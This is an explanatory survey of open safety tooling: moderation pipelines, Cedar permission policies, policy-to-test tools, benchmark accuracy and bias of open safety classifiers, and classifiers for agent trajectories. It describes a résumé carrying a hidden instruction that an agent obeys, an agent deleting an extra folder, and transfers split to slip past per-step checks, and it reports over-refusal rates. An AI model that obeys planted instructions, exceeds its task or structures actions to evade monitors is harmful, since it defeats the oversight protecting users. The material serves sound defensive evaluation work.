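Runtime toolkits mostly deal with one exchange at a time. A platform's moderators also need to spot patterns across many accounts, settle unclear cases and hear appeals. In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk on ROOST's tools, Blaede and Bertucio divide this work into four functions. Detection identifies harmful content, and investigation looks for patterns in attacks and the people behind them. In review, moderators assess flagged content and edge cases against the policy. Enforcement covers suspensions, bans and reports to the authorities.

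Osprey handles detection and investigation. The chat platform Discord developed it and donated it for release as open source (ROOST, 2025). It takes in events such as new posts, and data such as text, IP addresses and image hashes, which are fingerprints for recognising known images. Developers write rules in a restricted form of Python named Some Madeup Language. A rule might match any new post that contains a certain phrase, and WhenRules() can then label the post or ban its author. If accounts start spreading a violent manifesto, for example, investigators can search for its title and key phrases and turn what they find into rules.

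Osprey processes over 45 million events a day at the social network Bluesky, and Blaede and Bertucio report that the first set of automated rules produced more than 100,000 enforcement actions daily, or about one for every 450 events. People could not review most of these actions in advance, which makes it important that the platform handles complaints well.

ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes Coop as review and enforcement software that sends flagged content to the right queue, shows the reviewer the context, carries out the decision and records it. Administrators can turn on appeals, set how long a strike against a user lasts, and control which staff can do what. Coop can also file reports of child sexual abuse material directly with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives them.

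Osprey and Coop don't yet work together. ROOST is building a connection that would show Osprey's flags to reviewers in Coop and feed the reviewers' decisions back into Osprey's detection logic. Until it is finished, platforms that want such a connection have to build their own.

### Permissions instead of verdicts

Part of the shop's rule depends on whether the person asking is the customer whose data it is, which the text alone can't settle. An AI agent with access to the order system might look up one customer's data during another customer's session. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives this example and proposes to prevent it with authorisation, which means deciding whether the agent may make a particular tool call. AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing such permissions. In AWS's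 commercial agent service, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the Cedar policies.

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. The gateway allows a call only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. The order of the policies doesn't matter, and the same request always gets the same answer. The shop could write a policy that permits a lookup only when the customer number in the call matches the one in the customer's login token. If an attacker tricked the model into requesting someone else's record, the gateway would refuse.

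A classifier, by contrast, gives only an estimate, but it can take the meaning of text into account. Cedar works with structured facts, so it can compare a $480 refund with a $500 limit but can't determine whether an email's wording reveals a customer's illness. The shop would need Cedar to control which records the agent can open, and a classifier or detector to check what the agent writes.

Cedar's decisions also depend on the accuracy of the facts it receives. One of AWS's policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The model can't alter the customer facts in the login token, but the order date comes from the agent's own tool call. If the model supplied a false date within the 90-day limit, the gateway would approve the refund unless another part of the system checked the date. Cedar also checks only the calls that pass through the gateway.

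A permission can also contain a logical error. AWS gives the example of a policy meant to permit refunds for customers whose tier is "Gold" or "Platinum". The policy requires both tiers, so it never permits a refund. Another policy permits discounts on every order because its condition accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. Cedar's analysis tool finds such errors by converting the policies into mathematical formulas.

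The tool can also work out the effect of an edit. In one example, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An administrator narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 limited-edition items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks like a restriction. The tool reports that the new policy is more permissive, but it can't determine whether the shop intended that.

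### Turning policy documents into controls and tests

Many companies keep their rules for AI in long policy documents. Before deploying an agent, they have to work out which risks those documents cover, test the agent for them and set up controls. Red Hat argues that this process is slow and leaves a disconnected audit trail. In August, Red Hat (2026) announced asago, an open-source project meant to address these problems, with partners including IBM Research and North Carolina State University.

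The planned software would first match each policy requirement to risks listed in the IBM Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. A second component would turn the relevant risks into test scenarios for the particular agent, and existing testing tools would run them. A third would recommend guardrails for the failures, in a form engineers could deploy and retest. For the shop's clause, asago might generate a conversation in which someone poses as another customer, then recommend an output filter if the agent reveals an address. Red Hat intends the resulting record to link every control in the live system to the clause that justifies it.

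Most of this is still a plan, and Red Hat describes the project as being in its formation phase. People can already try some of the policy-mapping code, as well as midojo, a framework for testing whether instructions hidden in what an agent reads can hijack the agent. Red Hat's promise to cut deployment from months to days is a forecast. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system that takes a description of an AI application and suggests risks and matching mitigations.

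The mapping step matters most for the audit trail. If the software overlooks a clause, it won't generate a test or control for that clause, and every later record could still look complete. To catch the omission, someone who knows the policy would have to compare the list of risks with the original document.

Microsoft's ASSERT focuses on testing. *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains how it turns a plain-language requirement into an editable list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. For the shop, the list might permit reading an order to the customer who placed it and forbid reading it to anyone else. ASSERT then generates innocent and hostile test conversations, runs the agent through them, and records the agent's tool calls and replies. A language model judges each run and cites the behaviour and the step behind its verdict.

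In Microsoft's demonstration, a travel-planning agent had a 40% rate of refusing acceptable requests and a 60% rate of breaking the policy on the same five scenarios. A single combined score would not have shown that the agent was both too strict and too lax.

In Microsoft's internal studies, ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those of a comparable in-house method. Its judges typically agreed with human annotators 80–90% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another about 90% of the time. A developer whose agent scores two or three points higher after a fix therefore can't be sure that the agent improved, because the judge could account for the difference. Microsoft also warns that ASSERT's tests will be vague if the requirements are.

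Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) pairs ASSERT with the Agent Control Specification, a standard format for placing controls at five points in an agent's work: input, model, state, tool execution and output. A team can find failures with ASSERT, add controls, and then run ASSERT again. Microsoft calls the controls "deterministic", although they can include classifiers and language-model judges. The software can guarantee that a classifier runs before every reply, but the classifier can still be wrong.

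These projects differ widely in maturity. The middle column shows how the shop might use each one.

| Project | Possible use for the customer-data rule | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Block or mask names, email addresses and phone numbers | Part of a commercial Red Hat platform, though Red Hat advises against production use of its link to agents' tool calls |
| OpenGuardrails | Mask personal data, with settings for each application | Models and platform released; performance figures come from the developers |
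| Osprey | Flag accounts that repeatedly seek other people's data | In production at Discord and Bluesky |
| Coop | Send doubtful cases to a reviewer and record the decision | Version 1.0, which ROOST calls production-ready |
| Cedar | Refuse lookups of another customer's record | In use in AWS's commercial agent service |
| asago | Link the clause to tests and controls | Early development, with some parts available to try |
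| ASSERT | Test whether the agent leaks data | Released in June 2026, with internal validation by Microsoft |

### Does an audit trail show compliance?

Red Hat says that asago will log the evidence auditors need to demonstrate compliance. A good audit trail can show which version of a rule was in force on a given day, whether the check ran on a particular reply, what it returned, and which reviewer overruled it and why. If a customer complains of a leak, the shop can find out whether someone had switched the check off, it crashed, or it ran and missed the problem, and choose the repair accordingly.

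The trail is much weaker evidence that the check is accurate. Suppose the check performs like the invented classifier that caught 70 of the 100 violations in 10,000 messages and wrongly flagged 990 other messages. If those messages were the chatbot's replies and the violations were leaks, the 8,940 unflagged replies would go out, including 30 leaks, and the log would record "pass" for each one. Human reviewers won't find these leaks if they see only what the check blocked.

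To find the missed leaks, someone has to read a sample of the replies that passed. Only about one in 300 of these replies is a leak, so a random sample of 300 would contain one on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none. If the shop has followed Red Hat's advice and kept text out of its traces, it will also need to store some replies elsewhere, under tighter access, for this review.

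The trail also cannot show that the rule was right. It can prove that the software searched every reply for names, email addresses and phone numbers, but people who know the business and the law have to judge whether those three items adequately cover "personal data" and whether the shop's clause satisfies privacy law. Cedar's decisions raise the same problem, because a log can show that permissions were enforced perfectly even when they are too generous. Microsoft tells users not to treat an ASSERT evaluation as "a compliance certification" or as a substitute for human review.

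An auditor would learn more if the shop also included in the trail the check's error rates on a golden set of the shop's own replies and the name of the person who approved translating the clause into a list of three items.

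## How accurate are open safety classifiers?

The best open classifiers catch about nine in ten harmful prompts on public benchmarks and wrongly flag fewer than one in twenty harmless ones, according to their makers. In independent tests, accuracy is lower and varies much more, especially on new prompts. Accuracy also drops in some languages. Part of the difference arises because the labels in the tests often follow a different rule from the classifier's.

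### What the makers report

*HaloGuard 1.0* compares Astroware's two classifiers with eight other open ones on seven sets of prompts. The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9 out of 100, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 92.1. The paper gives its false positive and false negative rates as 3.5% and 9.6% in one place but 4.7% and 7.7% in another, so it is unclear which kind of error the larger model mainly reduces.

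The table shows the same report's F1 scores on four of the seven benchmarks and the average across all seven. PolyGuard is a multilingual classifier, and ToxicChat consists of messages people sent to a chatbot.

| Classifier | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat | WildGuard test | HarmBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 4B | 87.4 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 92.1 |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 83.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
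| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 74.1 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 98.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 72.1 | 70.8 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 85.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 97.2 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 80.5 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 70.0 |

Scores vary widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard 4 scores very well on HarmBench but poorly on ToxicChat. Two of the seven benchmarks, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful requests, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 on both. Without those two, the smaller HaloGuard averages 87.5, compared with 82.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 67.2 for Llama Guard 4. All three averages are lower than they are across the full set, but HaloGuard's lead is larger.

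OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the golden set's labels for every policy. The 120-billion-parameter version got 46.3% right, the 20-billion version got 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, got 52.2%. This test is much harder than the ones that produced F1 scores near 90. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the mistakes were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right only about 46% of the time.

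gpt-oss-safeguard's scores on two public benchmarks are easier to compare with other classifiers' results. Both versions had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set. On ToxicChat, the larger version scored 79.3 and the smaller one 79.9, so the additional 100 billion parameters didn't improve either result. The smaller HaloGuard scored higher on both sets, with less than a hundredth of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's parameters. This fits OpenAI's advice that a classifier trained on many good examples can beat one that reasons from a policy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI used its own policies for the first set and a short handwritten prompt for the second, and different wording might have changed gpt-oss-safeguard's scores.

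### Mislabelled test items

Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's errors on English benchmarks, comparing each one with the written constitution behind HaloGuard's training data. The reviewers decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in 731 cases and the classifier was wrong in 648, and left 41 unresolved. They judged 77% of the apparent misses to be mislabelled, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Prompts that the benchmarks had labelled harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

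The examples are convincing, but 95.3 is probably too high. The reviewers applied Astroware's rules, which HaloGuard had been trained on. They also checked only the answers marked wrong. Answers that matched a wrong label still counted as correct, so the review could raise the score but not lower it. Astroware didn't correct the other classifiers' scores in the same way, so 95.3 can't be compared with PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0.

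Even so, a difference of a few points on these benchmarks is weak evidence that one classifier is better than another. If 77% of all the smaller model's misses were mislabelled, then about 7% of the items labelled harmful would be harmless under HaloGuard's rules. A classifier that followed those rules perfectly would appear to miss at least that many, and could improve its score only by flagging items the rules treat as harmless, such as jokes about men. The corrections also raised HaloGuard's F1 by 4.4 points, which is more than its 3.9-point lead over PolyGuard-Qwen.

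Many benchmark labels that seem wrong may follow a different rule. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a separate audit of benchmark labels and attributes most disputes over ToxicChat to mismatched objectives and messy real conversations rather than careless annotators. ToxicChat labels toxic content and attempts to trick the chatbot separately. If someone combines the two labels into a single verdict, an exchange in which the chatbot refused such an attempt may count as unsafe, even though a classifier that judges the reply would reasonably pass it.

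*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) checked the labels in six benchmarks by having two AI models relabel 25 items from each. Agreement with the original labels was high overall, at 0.89 and 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the Aegis set it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. Most of the labels therefore seem reasonable. This is compatible with Astroware's result, because a small share of bad labels can account for most of a highly accurate classifier's remaining errors.

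### Tests by outsiders

Hu tested four open classifiers and six general-purpose open models on the same items, about 200 from each benchmark. Half the items were harmless, so a model gained nothing by flagging everything. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
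| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed far more harm. ShieldGemma's result is partly due to its policy, which covers only four kinds of harm, while the benchmarks include many others. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 85% of harmless items, which raised the general-purpose models' average false-alarm rate above that of most models in the group.

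Hu also tested two small closed models from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. The best open general-purpose model, Qwen2.5 32B, had a slightly higher F1 than either. These figures include a seventh benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, which Hu left out for the safety classifiers because it is outside their purpose. The figures therefore don't show how the closed models rank against the four classifiers in the table.

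OpenAI's tests compare the models more directly because all of them were given the same task. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard narrowly beat GPT-5 Thinking, a closed model from 2025, on the multi-policy test and led it by about three F1 points on the 2022 moderation set. GPT-5 Thinking led by one or two points on ToxicChat. Open classifiers can evidently match some closed models at safety classification, but neither study tested the strongest closed models of late 2026.

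Such comparisons are rare partly because providers' terms of service can restrict adversarial testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) left out commercial services for this reason and tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, which was one of the best scores on the new prompts.

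Young suspects that some classifiers had been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the test can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder by design, and only 10 of the 145 were harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts, so its score drops when there are few of them. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts in the whole test, so it was probably no worse at recognising the new ones.

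The change in the mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because that classifier caught 82% of harmful prompts overall. The small sample can't explain it either, because the margin of error was about 8 points and the drop was 57 points. Qwen3Guard really was much worse on the new prompts, though it might do better on new prompts that were no harder than the old ones. In general, classifiers are less accurate when people deliberately try to evade them.

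### Reasoning, answers and evidence

Some language models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on prompts, traces and answers. Four models, two of them modified to stop refusing, responded to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, which produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three other AI models labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote and quoted the passage that supported their verdict. People reviewed the items where no model in the majority had supplied an exact quotation.

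The classifiers' average F1 was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on reasoning traces, and 14 of the 18 followed that order. WildGuard fell from 86.4 on prompts to 59.6 on traces, so a good score on prompts is a poor guide to how well a classifier will check a model's reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard 8B, a classifier that explains its verdicts, scored highest on traces, at 84.3. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 87.0 on prompts, 81.4 on answers and 79.6 on traces. Traces may be harder to classify because most of these classifiers were developed for prompts and answers, and because a model can discuss a harmful request at length without helping with it.

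Wu and colleagues also checked the evidence cited by the three families of classifier that explain their verdicts (Octopus, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard). They measured the word overlap between this evidence and the passages the labelling models had quoted, using an F1 score that falls if the evidence omits relevant words or adds irrelevant ones. The highest score was 14.9%, for YuFeng-XGuard 8B on traces, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 10.7% on prompts.

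A 150-word explanation that contained exactly the right 12-word quotation would score only 2 × 12 / (150 + 12), or about 15%, so this result doesn't mean that 85% of the explanations were wrong. Harmless texts also have no obvious passage to quote as proof that they are harmless. But a moderator who wants the software to highlight the offending sentence can't rely on these explanations to identify it.

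The classifiers also had trouble naming the kind of harm. PolyGuard 8B was the best at judging whether a prompt was unsafe, with an F1 of 91.2, but scored only 16.6 on choosing the right category. Gpt-oss-safeguard was the best at choosing the category, with 62.3. Some of the errors probably arose because the classifiers' own categories didn't match the nine in TRACE. Still, a company that plans to send self-harm cases to one team and fraud to another needs to test how well a classifier assigns categories, separately from how well it detects unsafe prompts.

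TRACE's labels come mainly from AI models, so a high score shows that a classifier agrees with those models, which may make the same mistakes.

### Languages other than English

In TRACE, 17 of the 18 classifiers did better in Chinese than in English on prompts and answers, and all 18 did so on traces. Wu and colleagues sampled the two languages separately, so the Chinese prompts may have been easier.

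Classifiers usually do worse in languages with less training data. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested three existing classifiers on 80,601 harmful prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. They were generally less effective outside English, although the smallest Llama Guard caught only about 45% of prompts both in English and in the other languages. The paper presents a competing classifier, so its authors had an interest in finding a gap.

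Classifiers tested on African languages also did better in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests how well classifiers apply written policies, found the highest scores in English for every family of models. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 97.3 in English, and the paper calls such English results "a deceptive ceiling". *AfriGuard* (2026) trained small encoders that still did better in English, even though their training data included African languages.

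In other languages, HaloGuard mostly fails by flagging more harmless text rather than by missing more harm. The table shows the smaller model's error rates in a multilingual test by its makers.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
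| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The larger model still flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in the Indic languages tested and 52.6% of those in Southeast Asian languages. Astroware had tried to prevent this by including harmful and harmless examples in each language, but now calls that only a partial fix. It blames limited coverage of these languages in the training data and plans to add more harmless borderline examples.

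The same classifier flagged 4.3% of harmless English prompts on the seven benchmarks but 22.1% in this test. Most of the increase from 4.3% to the rates for Chinese or Arabic-script text could therefore come from the choice of test rather than the language.

OpenAI published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but these results measure how well the models answer general-knowledge questions. A model could answer such questions well in Swahili and still apply a moderation policy badly in that language.

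The language of the policy can also affect a classifier's scores. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests by Mozilla.ai on chatbot answers for refugees and asylum seekers, in which the checks gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi. The checks also often approved claims they could not verify from the text, such as that an aid organisation existed. When workshop participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search, 90% of the verdicts were the same. In one case where the verdicts differed, a search revealed a factual error and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline.

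### Harmless text about minorities and health

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers flag text more often when it mentions certain groups. The study ran three open classifiers, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, on sentences from the public web. The table shows the share of sentences each one flagged, counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as flags.

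| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All the rates are high because the sample contained only sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. The classifiers wouldn't flag 38% or 68% of ordinary writing about transgender people. The differences between groups are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't adjust for how many sentences about each group actually break a rule. For example, some web pages mention women because they advertise pornography. A simple list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, which suggests that sexual vocabulary, not nationality, caused many of the classifiers' flags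 too. A cleaner test would use sentences that differ only in the group they name.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a classifier had flagged. This figure isn't a false positive rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed and asked whether to remove each one from language model training data. One student would have kept an advertisement for call girls because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. A company running a homework assistant could agree and still block the advertisement.

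Other flags are hard to defend under any policy. Qwen3Guard labeled a sentence about how to examine a wart as controversial and categorized it under unethical acts, while the other two classifiers passed it. General-purpose models make similar mistakes. In Hu's test, two of them flagged a sentence in which someone called coming out to their parents hard but freeing.

Closed services also vary in how readily they flag text. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) compared four and found that Google's Cloud Natural Language service labelled a much larger share of comments unsafe than Google's Perspective or the services from OpenAI and Clarifai did. A developer who switches to a closed service still has to check it for over-blocking.

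### Can developers trust the scores?

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated classifier scores 0. In Hu's test, Aegis scored 0.076, WildGuard 0.092, Llama Guard 3 0.155 and ShieldGemma 0.178. The general-purpose models averaged 0.205, so their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

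*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) is less favourable to WildGuard. It finds that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are among the most accurate classifiers but have less reliable confidence scores, and that Qwen3Guard is often wrong with more than 90% confidence. The paper introduces a competing classifier, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average error, at 0.0875. The two studies may disagree about WildGuard because they used different benchmarks, and one of the benchmarks in Hu's study overlapped with WildGuard's training data.

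Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the gap between the two logits by a constant, T, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. If T is 4, a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.5, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Hu found that this reduced the general-purpose models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Scaling doesn't correct any verdicts, however, because every score stays on the same side of 0.5 and the items remain in the same order.

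That order matters if people will review the cases the model is least confident about. Hu simulated this by removing the least confident half of each model's verdicts. The error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for the general-purpose model Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2 7B. OLMo was confident in many of its mistakes, so a reviewer who saw only the doubtful cases would miss them.

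*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that classifiers gave noticeably different scores to paraphrases of the same response, and that smaller models were less consistent. Rewording a response may therefore change the verdict when its score is near the threshold.

### A million messages a day

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. At its benchmark error rates, the smaller HaloGuard would catch 905 of these and miss 95. It would also flag 4.3% of the other 999,000 messages, which is 42,957 false alarms. Of the 43,862 messages flagged, about 2% would be harmful, which is the classifier's precision.

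A moderator would have to read about 48 flagged messages to find a harmful one. At 30 seconds each, reviewing every flagged message would take roughly 365 hours a day. The false positive rate would have to fall nearly fifty-fold, to about 0.09%, for half the flagged messages to be harmful. A second, slower check can clear many of the false alarms, but blocking every message HaloGuard flagged would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong.

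The rarity of harm also affects which classifier is best. Hu expresses the expected cost per message as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the false negative rate, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. In Hu's results, Llama Guard 3 had fewer false alarms than WildGuard but missed about three times as much harm. On a test that is half harmful, WildGuard has the lower cost as long as a miss is at least about a third as bad as a false alarm. If only one message in a thousand is harmful, a miss has to be about 350 times as bad. That could be true of a credible threat to kill someone, but hardly of a rude joke.

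These estimates assume that benchmark error rates hold on live traffic, which they may not. The false positive rate could be well below 4.3%, because benchmarks often include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, while most real messages are about things like recipes and homework. It could also be much higher. At the 22.1% that HaloGuard recorded for English in its multilingual test, the service would get about 221,000 false alarms a day, and precision would fall below 0.5%.

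A developer can estimate a classifier's false positive rate by having people label a random sample of the service's own messages. However, harmful messages are usually too rare for such a sample to show how many the classifier misses.

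## Can they judge what an AI agent does as well as what a chatbot says?

Classifiers can't yet judge what an agent does as well as what a chatbot says. In published tests, most classifiers built for chatbots miss more than half of harmful agent behaviour. Classifiers trained on whole trajectories do much better, but on a recent 1,000-item test the best of them still missed about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories and flagged nearly a fifth of the safe ones. They also tend to classify behaviour after the agent has acted.

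### Where the harm can be

A chatbot does harm through what it writes, but an agent can also take harmful actions that its messages don't reveal. *ADR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a talk on agent security at Uber, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete folder "A" and finds that it has also deleted folder "A B". A filter that reads only the request and a final "done" would not flag either message.

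The danger can also come from a tool's reply. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes a case in which a recruitment assistant opens a résumé that contains a hidden instruction to ignore the earlier content and treat the record as validated. The assistant obeys and schedules an interview.

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Suppose a bank reviews every transfer of $10,000 or more, and an agent that needs to move about $30,000 makes three transfers of $9,999. A check that examines one transfer at a time will pass all three. François and colleagues call such attacks "compositional" and list the weak defences against them among the significant gaps in open safety tools.

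### What a trajectory classifier reads and returns

AgentDoG is an open safety classifier for agents. It reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and any written reasoning, and the results of those actions. The laboratory counts a trajectory as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. None of the three transfers is unsafe on its own, so the definition covers them only if the classifier considers the earlier transfers when judging each one.

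The verdict depends on what the agent does, not on whether harmful text appears. If the recruitment assistant had noticed the hidden instruction and ignored it, the trajectory would count as safe, even though it contains an attack.

A second version of the model labels each unsafe trajectory with where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm could follow. In the résumé case, the source might be labelled "indirect prompt injection". The laboratory argues that older lists mix these up by treating prompt injection, which is a cause, as an alternative to unauthorised access, which is a result.

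The training data is synthetic. Software picks one item from each of the three lists, plans a task around them, and writes out the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses. It can write the same scenario with an agent that falls for the attack or one that handles it properly. The training data for the first AgentDoG came from a pool of more than 100,000 trajectories. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), was trained on only about 1,000 examples. To choose them, the laboratory calculated how training on each candidate would change the model's weights, and kept those that most strongly favoured spotting a risk over missing it. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning that the new model learned to produce before its verdict.

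### How the scores compare

The laboratory's main test is ATBench. Its first version had 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe. The trajectories averaged about nine turns and used tools absent from AgentDoG's training data. Four AI models labelled each trajectory and disagreed about the safety of 227. Two human experts reviewed each disputed case, but people checked only a fifth of the rest.

On that version, the AgentDoG model with 4 billion parameters had an F1 of 93.0, while Llama Guard 4 scored 28.2 and Qwen3Guard 19.5. Neither of those two flagged a safe trajectory, but they caught only 16% and 11% of the unsafe ones. PolyGuard scored 77.0, so training on chat doesn't always lead to such low scores.

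The current version has 1,000 trajectories and is much harder. The same AgentDoG model's score fell to 71.1. GPT-5.2's score fell from 90.7 to 71.8, although its earlier score was inflated because it was one of the four labellers. The table shows results on the current version, with false positive rates calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories flagged | F1 |
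|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B, combined version | 76% | 19% | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% | 75.0 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | 80% | 35% | 74.3 |
| AgentDoG 4B (January 2026) | 89% | 61% | 71.1 |
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 66.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 31% | 17% | 41.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | Under 1% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | Under 1% | 0.8 |

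About half the items are unsafe, so flagging everything would earn an F1 of 66.4. The January model scores less than five points higher. AgentDoG 1.5 is clearly better, mainly because it flags fewer safe trajectories. But few companies could let it stop an agent automatically if it interrupted one in five safe tasks, or one in three.

The chat classifiers' scores partly reflect the different rules they apply. In another of the laboratory's cases, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list has a co-worker, a classmate and a gym trainer with that name, and the agent picks the co-worker without asking. This careless mistake falls outside a typical list of chatbot harms, such as hate speech and weapons advice. *AgentDoG* itself attributes much of the gap to the chat classifiers' training on single prompts and short conversations. Neither AgentDoG paper tested gpt-oss-safeguard,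 which could have used a policy written for agents.

AgentDoG 1.5's diagnoses are less reliable than its verdicts. The 4-billion-parameter model trained for diagnosis correctly identified the source of risk 75% of the time, the harm 63% and the kind of failure 27.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 34%, 30% and 13.5% on the same three categories. The combined version, which gave the best verdicts, correctly identified the kind of failure less than 10% of the time. An engineer might reasonably use these labels to sort incidents, but not to decide what to fix.

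### One classifier for chats and agents

A company that runs both a chatbot and an agent would prefer a single classifier for both. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to build one by showing a model the same case in several forms. They took 1,000 cases from public chat datasets and had a language model rewrite them as longer conversations, records of one agent using tools, and records of several agents working together. For example, a request to leak private data could become a tool call during an agent's task.

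They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to label each version correctly and to give versions of the same case similar internal representations and different cases dissimilar ones. They also trained it to match its confidence in one version to the probability it gave the right label in the others, with a heavier penalty for being too confident than for being too cautious.

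On ordinary chat tests, UniGuard lost only about a third of an F1 point on average, while its F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4. Training without the second aim, learning to match the different forms of a case, gave an ATBench F1 of only 42.6, so that aim evidently mattered. On two tests of written policies, UniGuard scored 64.8 and 74.9, compared with 60.6 and 65.9 for the first AgentDoG.

But a program that flags everything would also get an F1 of 66.4 on the 1,000-item ATBench. UniGuard may well be able to separate safe from unsafe trajectories, but this score doesn't show it, and the paper's main results don't split its errors into misses and false alarms.

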